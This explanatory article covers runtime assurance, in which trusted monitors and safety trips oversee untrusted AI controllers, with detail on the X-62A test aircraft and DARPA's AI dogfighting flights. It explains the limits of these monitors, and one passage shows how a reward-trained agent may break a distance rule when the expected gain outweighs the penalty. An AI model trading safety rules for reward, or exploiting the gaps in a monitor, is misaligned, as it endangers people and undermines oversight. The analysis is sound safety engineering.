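# Runtime assurance in flight tests of AI pilots and autonomous unmanned aircraft

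## How runtime assurance lets an untrusted controller fly

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a way to operate a vehicle whose controller nobody has proved safe. The untrusted, or primary, controller flies the vehicle as long as the vehicle can be kept within set limits. A simpler, trusted monitor checks the vehicle's state and the primary controller's commands at short, regular intervals. If a command would lead the vehicle to break a limit, the monitor changes the command or hands the vehicle to a backup controller, which may be just one fixed manoeuvre. Either action is called an intervention. Engineers have flown the method, or prepared it for flight, on a fighter aircraft with an AI pilot, small unmanned aircraft, aircraft that use neural networks for taxiing and collision avoidance, and spacecraft.

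Runtime assurance does not depend on AI, and one version already protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity (9 g), and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller was the student, but a neural network could fill that role without changes to the monitor or the pull-up, because neither depends on where the command came from. ASTM (2021), the standards body behind the F3269 practice for unmanned aircraft, calls the primary controller a "complex function" and the backup a "recovery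 function", and a safety monitor disengages the first and starts the second.

### Why testing and proof fall short

A neural network controller learns how to respond to each situation through training instead of following rules written by an engineer. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives numerical rewards or penalties, and adjusts its weights to increase the total reward. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of simulated interactions at thousands to millions. The trained network uses a large number of weights to map states to commands, and an inspector cannot tell from those weights what the aircraft will do in a state it never encountered in training.

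Testing alone cannot provide the missing assurance. Commercial aviation's strictest threshold is about one failure in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to log that many. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate in their hazard analysis that autonomous control would require hundreds of billions of test hours. Retraining the network would also cast doubt on the hours already flown.

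Proof methods have made some progress with deep neural networks, but these controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. Neogi, Young and Dill write in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that existing certification criteria also do not address some traits of advanced autonomous systems, such as behaviour that can differ between two runs from the same starting point.

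With runtime assurance, a vehicle stays within its limits whatever the primary controller does, provided the monitor catches every dangerous command in time and the backup controller can always recover. A safety proof can therefore focus on the monitor and backup. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) carried out such proofs at NASA using theorem-proving software. They treated the untrusted controller as a black box, assuming little more than bounds on its speed. Their results apply to mathematical models of unmanned aircraft, not flights, but the proof still holds if the network is replaced by another that respects the same bounds.

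Sources disagree on how far runtime assurance excuses a poorly tested primary controller. ASTM's practice promotes it for functions that have not gone through the traditional development process, but warns designers against using it to make up for poor design. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) is stricter, recommending to regulators that the duty to assure the primary controller remain, as a second layer of defence. A simple calculation supports the stricter position. If the backup fails once in every thousand calls, a primary controller that needs rescue once an hour will have an accident about every thousand hours, while one that needs rescue once in a thousand hours will have one about every million hours.

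### One control cycle

Each cycle starts with sensing. Instruments supply the vehicle's state, such as its position, speed and attitude, and the primary controller proposes a command. The monitor then runs a model of the vehicle forward by one time step to predict where that command would lead, and compares the predicted state with the limits. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the last step as a rule with two branches:

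- if the predicted next state lies in the safe set, the primary controller's command goes through unaltered;
- otherwise the backup controller's command goes to the vehicle instead.

The "safe set" contains only those states from which the vehicle can still be kept within its limits for all later time. A vehicle can be outside this set before it breaks any limit. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time. For a car that can brake at a rate a, at a distance d from the wall, the highest safe speed is √(2ad). If the car can brake at 8 m/s² and is 25 metres from the wall, that speed is 20 m/s. Weaker brakes shrink the safe set, so a designer must choose the backup before defining the set.

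Engineers can check whether the aircraft is inside the safe region in two ways. They can compute the region in advance and store it, so the onboard check takes little computation. But computing the region becomes intractable for complicated vehicles, and the computed regions tend to be smaller than necessary. Alternatively, the onboard computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check whether it stays within limits and ends in a safe state, such as a hover or a loiter circle. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but the forecast becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it runs.

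*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that onboard simulation can also replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe. ("Simplex" is the usual name for designs that switch between two controllers.) The backup only proposes recovery paths, which are checked during operation. If no new path passes the check, the vehicle follows the last one that did.

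### Switching, filtering and latching

The two-branch rule above is an example of switching, in which the backup's command completely replaces the primary controller's. Switching is easy to understand and check, but it can be rough. If the primary controller keeps steering the aircraft toward a limit, control may alternate rapidly between the two controllers. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out actuators.

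Filtering changes the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires. At each step, an optimiser searches for the safe command closest to the original, often using control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that tighten as the vehicle nears a limit. If a network commands a steep turn towards another aircraft, a filter might allow a shallower turn, whereas a switch would break off the manoeuvre. Filtering needs more computation than switching and relies more heavily on the vehicle model.

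Hobbs and colleagues combined a filter and a switch in their plan for a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which a learned controller would bring a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader. The filter would handle collision avoidance and the geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross. The test aircraft's safety trips, which disconnect an experimental controller when a limit is reached, would back up the filter by acting as a switch, and a human safety pilot could take over at any time.

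Designers must also decide when the primary controller gets the vehicle back. In an unlatched design, control returns as soon as the danger condition clears. In a latched design, the backup keeps control until set conditions are met, such as a fixed time passing or a person approving the return. Auto GCAS is latched during its manoeuvre and holds the pull-up until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Unlatched designs interrupt the primary controller for less time but are more prone to chatter, so designers often require extra margin before returning control.

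### Why the override must start early

For example, an aircraft might be flying at 150 m/s in a 20-degree dive above an altitude floor. The backup is a 3 g pull-up, and the aircraft begins to respond one second after the monitor detects the danger.

During that second the aircraft keeps descending at 150 × sin 20°, or about 51 m/s, so it loses about 51 metres. It then pulls up along an arc. The wings produce 3 g, of which roughly 1 g holds the aircraft up and 2 g bends the flight path. The radius of the arc is speed squared divided by that 2 g acceleration, 150² / (2 × 9.81), or about 1,147 metres. While levelling out from 20 degrees, the aircraft loses a height equal to the radius times (1 − cos 20°), or about 69 metres. The override must therefore begin at least 120 metres above the floor. At 119 metres it is too late to keep the aircraft above the floor, even though the aircraft has broken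 no limit and may appear to be flying normally.

| Case | Lost in the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Override must begin at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s delay, 3 g | 51 m | 69 m | 120 m |
| 2 s delay, 3 g | 103 m | 69 m | 172 m |
| 1 s delay, 5 g | 51 m | 35 m | 86 m |

The aircraft loses another 51 metres of altitude for every further second of delay. An error in the altitude reading shifts the bottom of the recovery by the same amount. If the altimeter reads 30 metres too high, the monitor acts at an indicated 120 metres when the true height is 90, and the aircraft bottoms out 30 metres below the floor. If it reads 30 metres too low, the aircraft bottoms out 30 metres above the floor, but the monitor interrupts the dive more than half a second earlier than necessary.

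The NASA proofs contain the same two terms. In one case modelled by Slagel and colleagues, an unmanned aircraft meets another head-on and the backup controller sidesteps. The monitor must switch to the backup when the gap between the aircraft is D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)), where D is the required separation, V the top speed of each aircraft, τ the longest time between two checks and A the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time the sidestep takes, and τ is a delay that adds 2V to the gap for each second it lasts. The team also needed an upper limit on τ to complete the proof, which sets a minimum sampling rate for the sensors.

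### What every design assumes

The dive calculation is valid only if several assumptions are true. If any of them is wrong, the monitor can fail even when the primary controller behaves normally.

The monitor needs correct sensor data, so Brat and Pai recommend that it confirm that its inputs are valid and trusted. Hobbs and colleagues note in their tutorial that a failed navigation unit could lead the F-16's Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft inverted and pull it into the ground. The system therefore runs integrity checks and does not start a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

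The vehicle model must also be accurate enough to predict the aircraft's escape path. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) compared a NASA system's predicted escape paths with the paths of a simulated Cessna 172. The predictions were accurate in most conditions but drifted from the simulated path in left turns. In the team's larger set of simulations, left-turning escapes avoided the ground in 96.61% of cases and right-turning ones in 98.78%. The model error probably contributed to that difference, though the comparison does not isolate its effect.

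The backup has to work from every state in which the monitor might switch to it, not just typical ones. In the dive, if the backup delivers 2 g instead of the 3 g the designer assumed, the height lost in the pull-up doubles, to 138 metres. The handover must also not upset the vehicle.

Finally, the monitor must be independent of the system it watches. If both rely on the same faulty altimeter, both will have the wrong altitude and the monitor will not raise an alarm. A shared computer or power supply creates the same problem. Neogi and colleagues also require that engineers assure the monitor to a higher level than the system it watches, and that they can state the safety property clearly. A monitor enforces only the limits it was given, and a learned controller may cause harm without breaking any of them.

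### Late and needless intervention

A monitor can act too late or not at all, letting the vehicle break its limit, or it can act unnecessarily. Raising the trigger height makes late or missed interventions less likely but needless ones more likely.

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. They had a practical reason. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers derived the criterion that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the dive above, the aircraft descends 77 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the acceptable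 band for starting a recovery would run from 120 to about 197 metres above the floor. Sensor error, model error and delay all have to fit inside that band.

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, point out that military aircraft can pull up hard, which lets them come closer to terrain before the system has to act, whereas certified autopilots in light aircraft generally command less than 2 g. Early flight data suggested to them that a choice of several escape paths can make up for some of the difference. For the F-16, Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours, all with human pilots as the primary controller, and a final low-level flight without a needless activation.

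The NASA system in the Cessna study missed few ground collisions in simulation, but recorded flight data showed that it would often intervene without need. Hook and colleagues found that it prevented a collision in 98.45% of cases across more than 60,000 simulated conditions. When they fed it the recorded tracks of more than 8,000 real flights by human pilots, it would have intervened unnecessarily at least once in 34.05% of them, mostly near airports.

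A human pilot might lose patience with needless interventions and switch the monitor off. A learned primary controller won't, but in a flight test each needless intervention can spoil a test point, the planned condition or manoeuvre the team set out to measure, because the data then describe the backup's flying instead of the network's.

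## The X-62A test aircraft and its safety trips

AI pilots have flown the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 fighter at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. It is a variable-stability aircraft, so its computers can make it respond to the controls like a different design. Test pilots can use it to learn how a new fighter would handle before that fighter exists, and engineers can try out new control laws, the rules that turn stick movements into movements of the tail and wing surfaces. Some of those control laws turn out to be bad, so the aircraft has always needed a trusted monitor and a quick way to return to flying like an ordinary F-16. The school could therefore put AI pilots in place of the experimental control law and keep the existing monitor.

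### How one aircraft imitates another

If a gust raises an aircraft's nose, the tail pushes it back down, the nose overshoots, and the aircraft nods until the motion dies out. A computer can change this motion by measuring the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and moving the tail in proportion. The aircraft then feels stiffer or looser in pitch to the pilot than it would without the computer.

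In a simplified model, the square of the nodding frequency equals the aircraft's own stiffness plus the stiffness the computer adds. An aircraft that nods at 2 radians per second has a stiffness of 4. If the computer adds 5, the total is 9 and the aircraft nods at 3 radians per second. Feedback from the pitch rate, the speed at which the nose rises or falls, changes how fast the nodding dies out.

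The first project to use the finished aircraft worked this way. In September 1995, four human test pilots landed it with ten different combinations of frequency and damping, usually without knowing which one they had (Kivioja, Larson and colleagues, 1996, *A Limited Evaluation of Predicting Pilot Opinion of Aircraft Handling Qualities*). An evaluation pilot flew the imitation from the front seat, and a safety pilot in the rear seat had a separate set of controls. Analysis after the flights showed that the imitation was imperfect, with less damping than the team had asked for in all ten combinations.

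A later upgrade added model following. The computer runs a mathematical model of another aircraft, calculates how that aircraft would respond to stick inputs, and makes the F-16 respond the same way.

Calspan, which supplies the X-62A's simulation system, also owns and operates a similar aircraft, an LJ-25 Learjet with a variable-stability system and its own safety trips. The Test Pilot School hires the Learjet, and Hobbs and colleagues considered both aircraft for "Have Leash", their hypothetical test of a wingman flown by a learned controller.

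### From the NF-16D to the X-62A

The aircraft first flew in April 1992 as the NF-16D VISTA, short for Variable-stability In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*, it made 95 early flights with an engine nozzle that could tilt the thrust. The Air Force received it in January 1995.

According to Weingarten (2004), in *Flight and Aerospace Research*, the Air Force Research Laboratory decided in early 1999 to stop operating test aircraft. It tried to hand VISTA's operation to the contractor that already flew it, but liability insurance for a test F-16 was unobtainable. The Test Pilot School took VISTA instead. The aircraft moved to Edwards Air Force Base in October 2000 and was formally transferred in January 2002.

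The Air Force renamed the NF-16D VISTA the X-62A on 14 June 2021, during an upgrade meant to prepare it for autonomous flight. William Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, said it had by then given almost a thousand students and staff practice in testing aircraft, including ones with dangerously poor handling. He said it was being upgraded because the school had found uses that the original designers never foresaw and was running into the limits of the old equipment (Casem, 2021, *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A*).

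### The path of a command

An AI pilot in the X-62A does not move the control surfaces directly. Its command passes through several stages:

1. The experimental controller receives the aircraft's state and returns a command, such as a roll rate and a load factor. (Load factor is the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, which the crew feel as g.)
2. The System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), made by Lockheed Martin, supplies the state to the controller and translates its commands. Breaking Defense (2023) describes SACS as an architecture that can host autonomy software from different organisations.
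3. The VISTA Simulation System works out how far each control surface should move.
4. The actuators move the tail, wing surfaces and rudder.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second stage's translation in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. In their 2024 flights, a human pilot flew the aircraft and the experimental software was a safety filter. SACS converted the filter's load-factor commands into pitch rates for the lower layers, while roll-rate commands needed no conversion.

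In their aircraft model, the pitch rate with the wings level is g(n − cos θ)/V, where n is the load factor, θ the pitch angle and V the airspeed. A 4 g command in level flight at 200 m/s therefore gives a pitch rate of 9.81 × 3 / 200, or about 0.15 radians per second (a little over 8 degrees per second).

Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) explains that the simulation system runs alongside the F-16's original flight control computer and does not replace it. The safety trips depend on this arrangement because if they cut the experimental path, a complete and proven F-16 control system can still fly the aircraft.

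### What happens in a safety trip

The aviation news outlet The Air Current reports that the safety system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. The experimental controller is the primary controller, the trip logic is the monitor, and the F-16's own control system and the safety pilot together are the backup.

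A trip acts as a switch rather than a filter. In practice it is latched, because the crew must re-engage the experimental controller before that controller can fly the aircraft again.

In their hazard analysis, Hobbs and colleagues list example quantities that the trips on the X-62A or the Learjet may monitor. They include these:

| Quantity | What it measures | Why it needs a limit |
|---|---|---|
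| Angle of attack | Angle between the wing and the oncoming air | Too high an angle can stall the wing |
| Sideslip | Angle at which air meets the nose from one side | Large angles load the fin and can lead to loss of control |
| Load factor | Lift relative to weight | Too much can damage the structure or make the crew black out |
| Airspeed | Speed through the air | Control weakens at low speed and loads grow at high speed |
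| Surface rates | How fast the tail, ailerons and rudder move | An actuator at its top speed lags behind its commands |

How fast the control surfaces move can determine whether an aircraft is controllable. In the 1995 landing tests, Kivioja and colleagues recorded the tail surfaces reaching their maximum rate while the aircraft oscillated in pitch. The pilot's corrections were adding to the oscillation. A neural network that reverses its commands rapidly could produce the same lag between command and surface movement.

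Other trips protect against faults in the test equipment. Kivioja and colleagues counted over 100 automatic trips in 1995, covering excessive loads, sensor and computer failures, and structural vibration. The later figure of over 200 may reflect additions or just different counting, since it is for limits rather than trips. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005) says that an automatic monitor, the quad-redundant VISTA Integrity Monitor, backed up the safety pilot at that time. Its four parallel channels make it unlikely that one failed component would leave the aircraft unprotected.

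Gray, a safety pilot on the AI dogfighting flights, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting". The pilot almost has to take a breath, he said, because "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better."

The delay he describes occurs because the aircraft keeps the speed, bank angle and rotation that the controller's commands produced, even after the controller is disconnected. An aircraft rolling toward inverted with its nose dropping will keep doing so for a moment after the trip. The recovery has to stop the rotation before bringing the aircraft back to level flight.

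The crew has time to pause after a safety trip at high altitude, but not during a landing. In the 1995 tests, the evaluation pilot began a sideways correction toward the runway at 300 feet above the ground, and the safety pilot had to take over immediately if the system tripped. The team therefore flew the combinations with the worst predicted handling at about 10,000 feet before trying to land with them.

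### What the upgrade replaced

Most of the evidence that the trips work comes from flights made before AI pilots flew the aircraft. The Air Current reports that the trips were first proven in the late 1990s, and the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy* refers to 30 years of demonstrated onboard protection. That history would be weaker evidence if the Air Force had rebuilt the trips along with everything else.

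Published accounts seem to conflict on whether the upgrade replaced the safety trips. Casem wrote in 2021 that the upgrade would "fully replace" the VISTA Simulation System. The Air Current later reported that the core system of safety trips had remained unchanged, and Gray confirmed this, saying "we left those alone."

The Air Force most likely replaced the simulation equipment and kept the safety equipment. Breaking Defense describes the new simulation system as a modernised version of the same capability. Calspan calls it the third iteration, first flown on 20 September 2022, and says that tests rely on the aircraft's unmodified safety systems. Weingarten describes a similar replacement around 1999, when engineers moved the existing simulation software onto new Pentium-based computers.

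If the trips are part of the simulation system, as Hobbs and colleagues describe them, a full replacement of that system would have removed them too. Calspan's 2005 description of a separately named integrity monitor fits the later accounts better. Alternatively, the Air Force may have carried the old limits over unchanged to new hardware. The trip logic's earlier record would then still apply, but the new hardware would have needed its own testing.

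### A smaller envelope and a low-risk rating

An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, loads and angles at which it can fly safely. Experiments on the X-62A have to stay inside a smaller envelope than the F-16's. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the margin between the two gives the safety pilot room to recover if a test exceeds its limits.

Suppose an airframe can bear 9 g and an experimental controller is raising the load factor by 6 g per second. If the load keeps rising at that rate for 0.3 seconds after the trip, it increases by another 1.8 g, so the trip must act at 7.2 g or lower. These are not the X-62A's settings, but every limit on a fast-changing quantity needs such a margin.

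The smaller envelope also makes it easier for the backup to take over. Pilots have flown the F-16 throughout its full envelope for decades, so when a trip acts well inside that envelope, the safety pilot receives an aircraft in a condition the F-16's control system can already manage.

Gray told The Air Current that every flight test the school had done with AI pilots was rated "low risk". In flight testing, he said, that means the test point is no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. The rating is the test organisation's judgement about added danger, and it depends on the trips and the safety pilot. It is a very poor measure of how well the AI flies. Tests of a neural network that caused a trip at every test point could still be rated low risk, provided each recovery worked. The rating would not carry over to the same network in an aircraft without trips.

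The arrangement also makes the work much faster. In 2005 Calspan described the simulation system as not critical to flight safety, which allowed engineers to make quick changes without extensive verification. AI developers benefited from the same principle. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that two teams flew AI agents in 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, and that engineers could switch between the teams' algorithms in minutes. An official from one team said the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety issues, and called the safety trip system key to that pace. The Air Force Test Center's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* reports a turnaround of as little as 14 hours for some updated agents.

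The safety argument for the X-62A still holds after a network is retrained, because it depends on equipment that the developers do not change. Retraining does, however, make data about the old network's skill out of date.

The trips can limit what experimenters are able to test. Kivioja and colleagues started with 18 combinations of frequency and damping but dropped six before the main tests because they caused safety trips in flight or matched the requested behaviour poorly. Singletary and colleagues argue that conservative trips can stop an aircraft from doing the demanding manoeuvres a test is meant to examine.

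Developers of learned controllers can plan for safety trips during training. Hobbs and colleagues propose ending a simulated training episode whenever the network reaches a trip limit. The network then earns no further reward, which should teach it to stay clear of the limits.

### What the trips leave uncovered

A safety trip that monitors only the aircraft's own motion cannot detect dangers outside the aircraft. For example, two jets flying straight and level towards each other at 200 m/s from four kilometres apart will collide in ten seconds, but angle of attack, sideslip, load factor and airspeed will be normal in both. These readings would also be normal in an aircraft that cruises smoothly out of its test range and into airliner traffic.

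The "Have Leash" plan therefore needed its separate filter for collision avoidance and the geofence. Hobbs and colleagues guarded against hitting the ground by keeping the whole test between a minimum and a maximum altitude. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulated test of a separate system of this kind on a model of the X-62A derived from flight data. A neural network flew the simulated aircraft, which started out heading toward another, so the runtime assurance system had to supply the evasive manoeuvre.

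A safety trip on the X-62A disconnects the whole experimental package, including any collision avoidance software inside it. If that software commanded a turn hard enough to reach a load-factor limit, the trip would disconnect it mid-escape, and the safety pilot would have to finish the maneuver. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the collision avoidance and geofence system to work within the trip thresholds, which means it has to start its turns earlier than it would if it could use the F-16's full performance.

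In Have Raider, an earlier VISTA project, a conventional autonomous controller flew VISTA into formation with another aircraft. The safety pilot had the main responsibility for avoiding that aircraft. VISTA also carried an automatic air collision avoidance system, but it only recorded when it would have acted.

Rules of engagement are even harder to turn into trips. Such a rule might forbid attacking head-on or inside a certain distance. To enforce it, a monitor would need data on where the opponent is and whether the aircraft is attacking, and the aircraft's own load factor provides neither. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that the AI agents flown in December 2022 stayed within real airspace boundaries while they manoeuvred. That result describes how the primary controllers behaved, and trips on angle of attack or airspeed would not have stopped an agent that strayed.

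The danger of some hazards depends on how long they last. Flying briefly through the lead aircraft's jet wash may do no harm, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Losing sight of the leader for a few seconds may also be acceptable. Hobbs and colleagues class these as soft constraints. They would use these constraints to shape the network's training and ask the safety pilot to watch for violations in flight.

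## AI pilots in the X-62A: dogfights and intercepts, 2022 to 2026

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019, used machine-learned controllers to fly the X-62A during air combat manoeuvres. The aircraft's safety trips could not keep these AI pilots at a safe distance from an opponent or enforce the rules of a practice fight. The ACE teams therefore trained the AI pilots, which they called agents, to follow those rules, and human safety pilots flew on board in case the training failed.

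DARPA chose dogfighting, which is combat between aircraft within sight of each other, as its test problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), written by one of the competing teams, says that human pilots must master basic dogfighting manoeuvres before missions such as escorting other aircraft. Dogfighting is also dangerous. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades.

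### The simulated trials of 2020

The AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020 took place entirely in simulation. Eight research teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s one-on-one. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which developed the simulation environment, reports that the winning agent then beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator.

The competing team in the 2021 paper used hierarchical reinforcement learning. It trained several policies to turn the situation into commands, with each policy specialised for one part of a fight. A higher-level controller chose among them as the fight developed.

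The 5–0 score is weak evidence about flying a real fighter. Defense News (2024) reports that nobody had yet trained the agents to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from damaging the jet. Ignoring those guidelines could give an agent a large advantage. For example, if a simulator let an agent pull 12 g while a human pilot stopped at 9 g, the agent's turn radius in a level turn at 200 m/s would be about 340 metres and the human's about 460 metres. It is unclear how much this freedom contributed to the score.

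### December 2022: a real aircraft and simulated opponents

Agents from four teams flew the X-62A in early December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists them as EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and each flight included many test points with different starting conditions and opponents. A safety pilot was on board to take control if necessary.

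The agents could move from simulator to aircraft because the interface stayed much the same. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, said in a DARPA video that the agents sent commands to the aircraft as if to a simulated model of it. DARPA had planned an intermediate phase with smaller aircraft but skipped it. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the program manager, said skipping it saved a year or more.

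Hefron reported no major issues but said the flights showed "some differences" from the simulation results. He did not say what they were, so their effect on safety is unclear. The agents might only have needed retuning if the aircraft rolled a little more slowly than its model, but an agent passing closer to its simulated opponent than it had in training would be directly relevant to safety.

The amount of flying is also uncertain. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* gives a 17-hour period, but DARPA describes flights over several days, so the 17 hours are probably total flying time. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported 12 flights in December, but these were part of a wider test event that included the laboratory's own work, so they cannot all be counted as ACE flights.

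At least one more team joined the program that year. The Air Force and MIT formed the team in 2022, and it trained a liquid time-constant network, a neural network whose units respond faster or slower depending on their input. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the network was ready to fly the aircraft within six months, whereas other ACE training could take years. The program set what the teams' agents could observe, which commands they could give, their task and how they trained.

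DARPA also wanted to know whether human pilots trusted the agents enough to leave the dogfighting to them and concentrate on managing the wider battle. Test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses.

### September 2023: a crewed opponent

In September 2023, after another round of flights in April, the agents fought a standard F-16 flown by a human pilot. The dogfights took place over two weeks near Edwards Air Force Base. The agents' aircraft had a learned primary controller, and two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between agents.

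The team started with set-ups in which the X-62A had to defend itself, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The defensive set-ups were probably safer because the human pilot was chasing the X-62A and could break off. In a nose-to-nose pass, safety depends on both aircraft, and there is much less time to correct a mistake.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Defense News took this to be the speed of each jet, but it could be the speed at which they approached each other, which would mean about 600 miles per hour each. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a higher figure, Mach 2.

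If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the gap between the jets shrank by 1,760 feet every second. On a collision course, they would close a 2,000-foot gap in 1.1 seconds, and a safety pilot would have to notice the danger, decide to act and move the aircraft within that time. At that distance, the safety of a pass depends mostly on what the agent and the opposing pilot have already done.

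The Air Force counts 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. (Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights, which conflicts with the Air Force's dates.) Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes almost daily reprogramming. Engineers loaded new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off.

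The 21 flights were therefore a test of many agents in many versions, not a long record for any one of them.

### How the agents learned the rules

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Department of Defense program update that lists the agents' safety and ethical requirements. The safety requirements covered the flight envelope and collisions with the ground or other aircraft. The ethical requirements included combat training rules, which are the safety and conduct rules military pilots follow in practice combat. They also included weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, so an agent had to consider where it was allowed to shoot and what else was in the way.

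The agents learned mainly through rewards, and Hefron told reporters that the agents taught themselves to dogfight in "billions" of simulations. The developers added the limits on structural loads before live flight. Valpiani said agents moved to the aircraft only after they were routinely safe in simulation.

An agent that learns a rule through rewards may still break it if the expected gain is large enough. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a win and loses 10 for breaking the minimum distance. An aggressive turn raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which adds 0.2 points on average, but carries a 1% chance of breaking the distance rule, which subtracts 0.1 points on average. The net gain is positive, so training will encourage the turn. A large enough penalty would discourage this turn, but the agent would still be trading the rule against the win. A monitor with the same distance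 limit would block the turn whenever it predicted a breach, however much the agent stood to gain.

The ACE teams could not formally prove that training had worked. The Department of Defense says they developed their methods "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy", so they relied on simulations and flights for evidence of compliance. In a DARPA video, Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning agents for flight-critical systems.

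Reports on the program sometimes confuse the rules the agents were trained to follow with the aircraft's safety trips. The War Zone describes the trips as part of the agents and says they help prevent collisions and improper use of weapons. The article probably combines two layers of protection, since the trips are separate equipment.

### What the safety claims cover

Kohler writes that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but "did not have to activate the safety switch at any point during the dogfights". Other accounts of the same program make slightly different claims:

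| Account | Claim | Flights it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kohler | Pilots did not have to activate the safety switch | The dogfights |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | Pilots never had to take control away from the AI | The flights before the dogfights |
| Defense News | Pilots never had to take over flying | Unclear: the dogfights or all 21 flights |
| Speaker in DARPA's video | No violations of the training rules | "This test campaign" |

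Kohler's claim is about the pilots' actions, so it would still be true if safety trips, which disconnect the agent automatically, had ended several of the fights. The Defense News version is stronger because a trip hands the aircraft to the safety pilot. If the pilots never took over, no trip disconnected an agent on those flights. But that version is a reporter's paraphrase of a briefing, and the officials may have meant only that no pilot chose to intervene.

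None of these accounts reports an automatic trip or a broken rule during the ACE flights, but none states that there were no trips. A count of trips, with the limit that caused each one, would show how often the agents needed the monitor. Without that count, the flights are good evidence that the combination of agent, trips and pilots worked, but much weaker evidence about the agents alone.

The claim about training rules, which The War Zone quotes from the video, covers more hazards because the rules deal with other aircraft as well as the X-62A's own motion. The same speaker said the aircraft's safety features let the team take "elevated technical risks" with the agents. The phrase "this test campaign" could refer to September 2023 or to the whole series of flights. It is also unclear how the team checked for violations and whether a brief or marginal breach would have counted.

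The 2,000-foot figure is the only separation officials gave. It may have been the closest approach the plan allowed, or closer than anyone intended. The human pilot in the F-16 may also have helped keep the pass safe by turning away early.

### The missing scores

Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the AI's win/loss ratio in the dogfights for "national security" reasons. Hefron said the dogfights were meant to show that the team could test AI agents safely in air combat.

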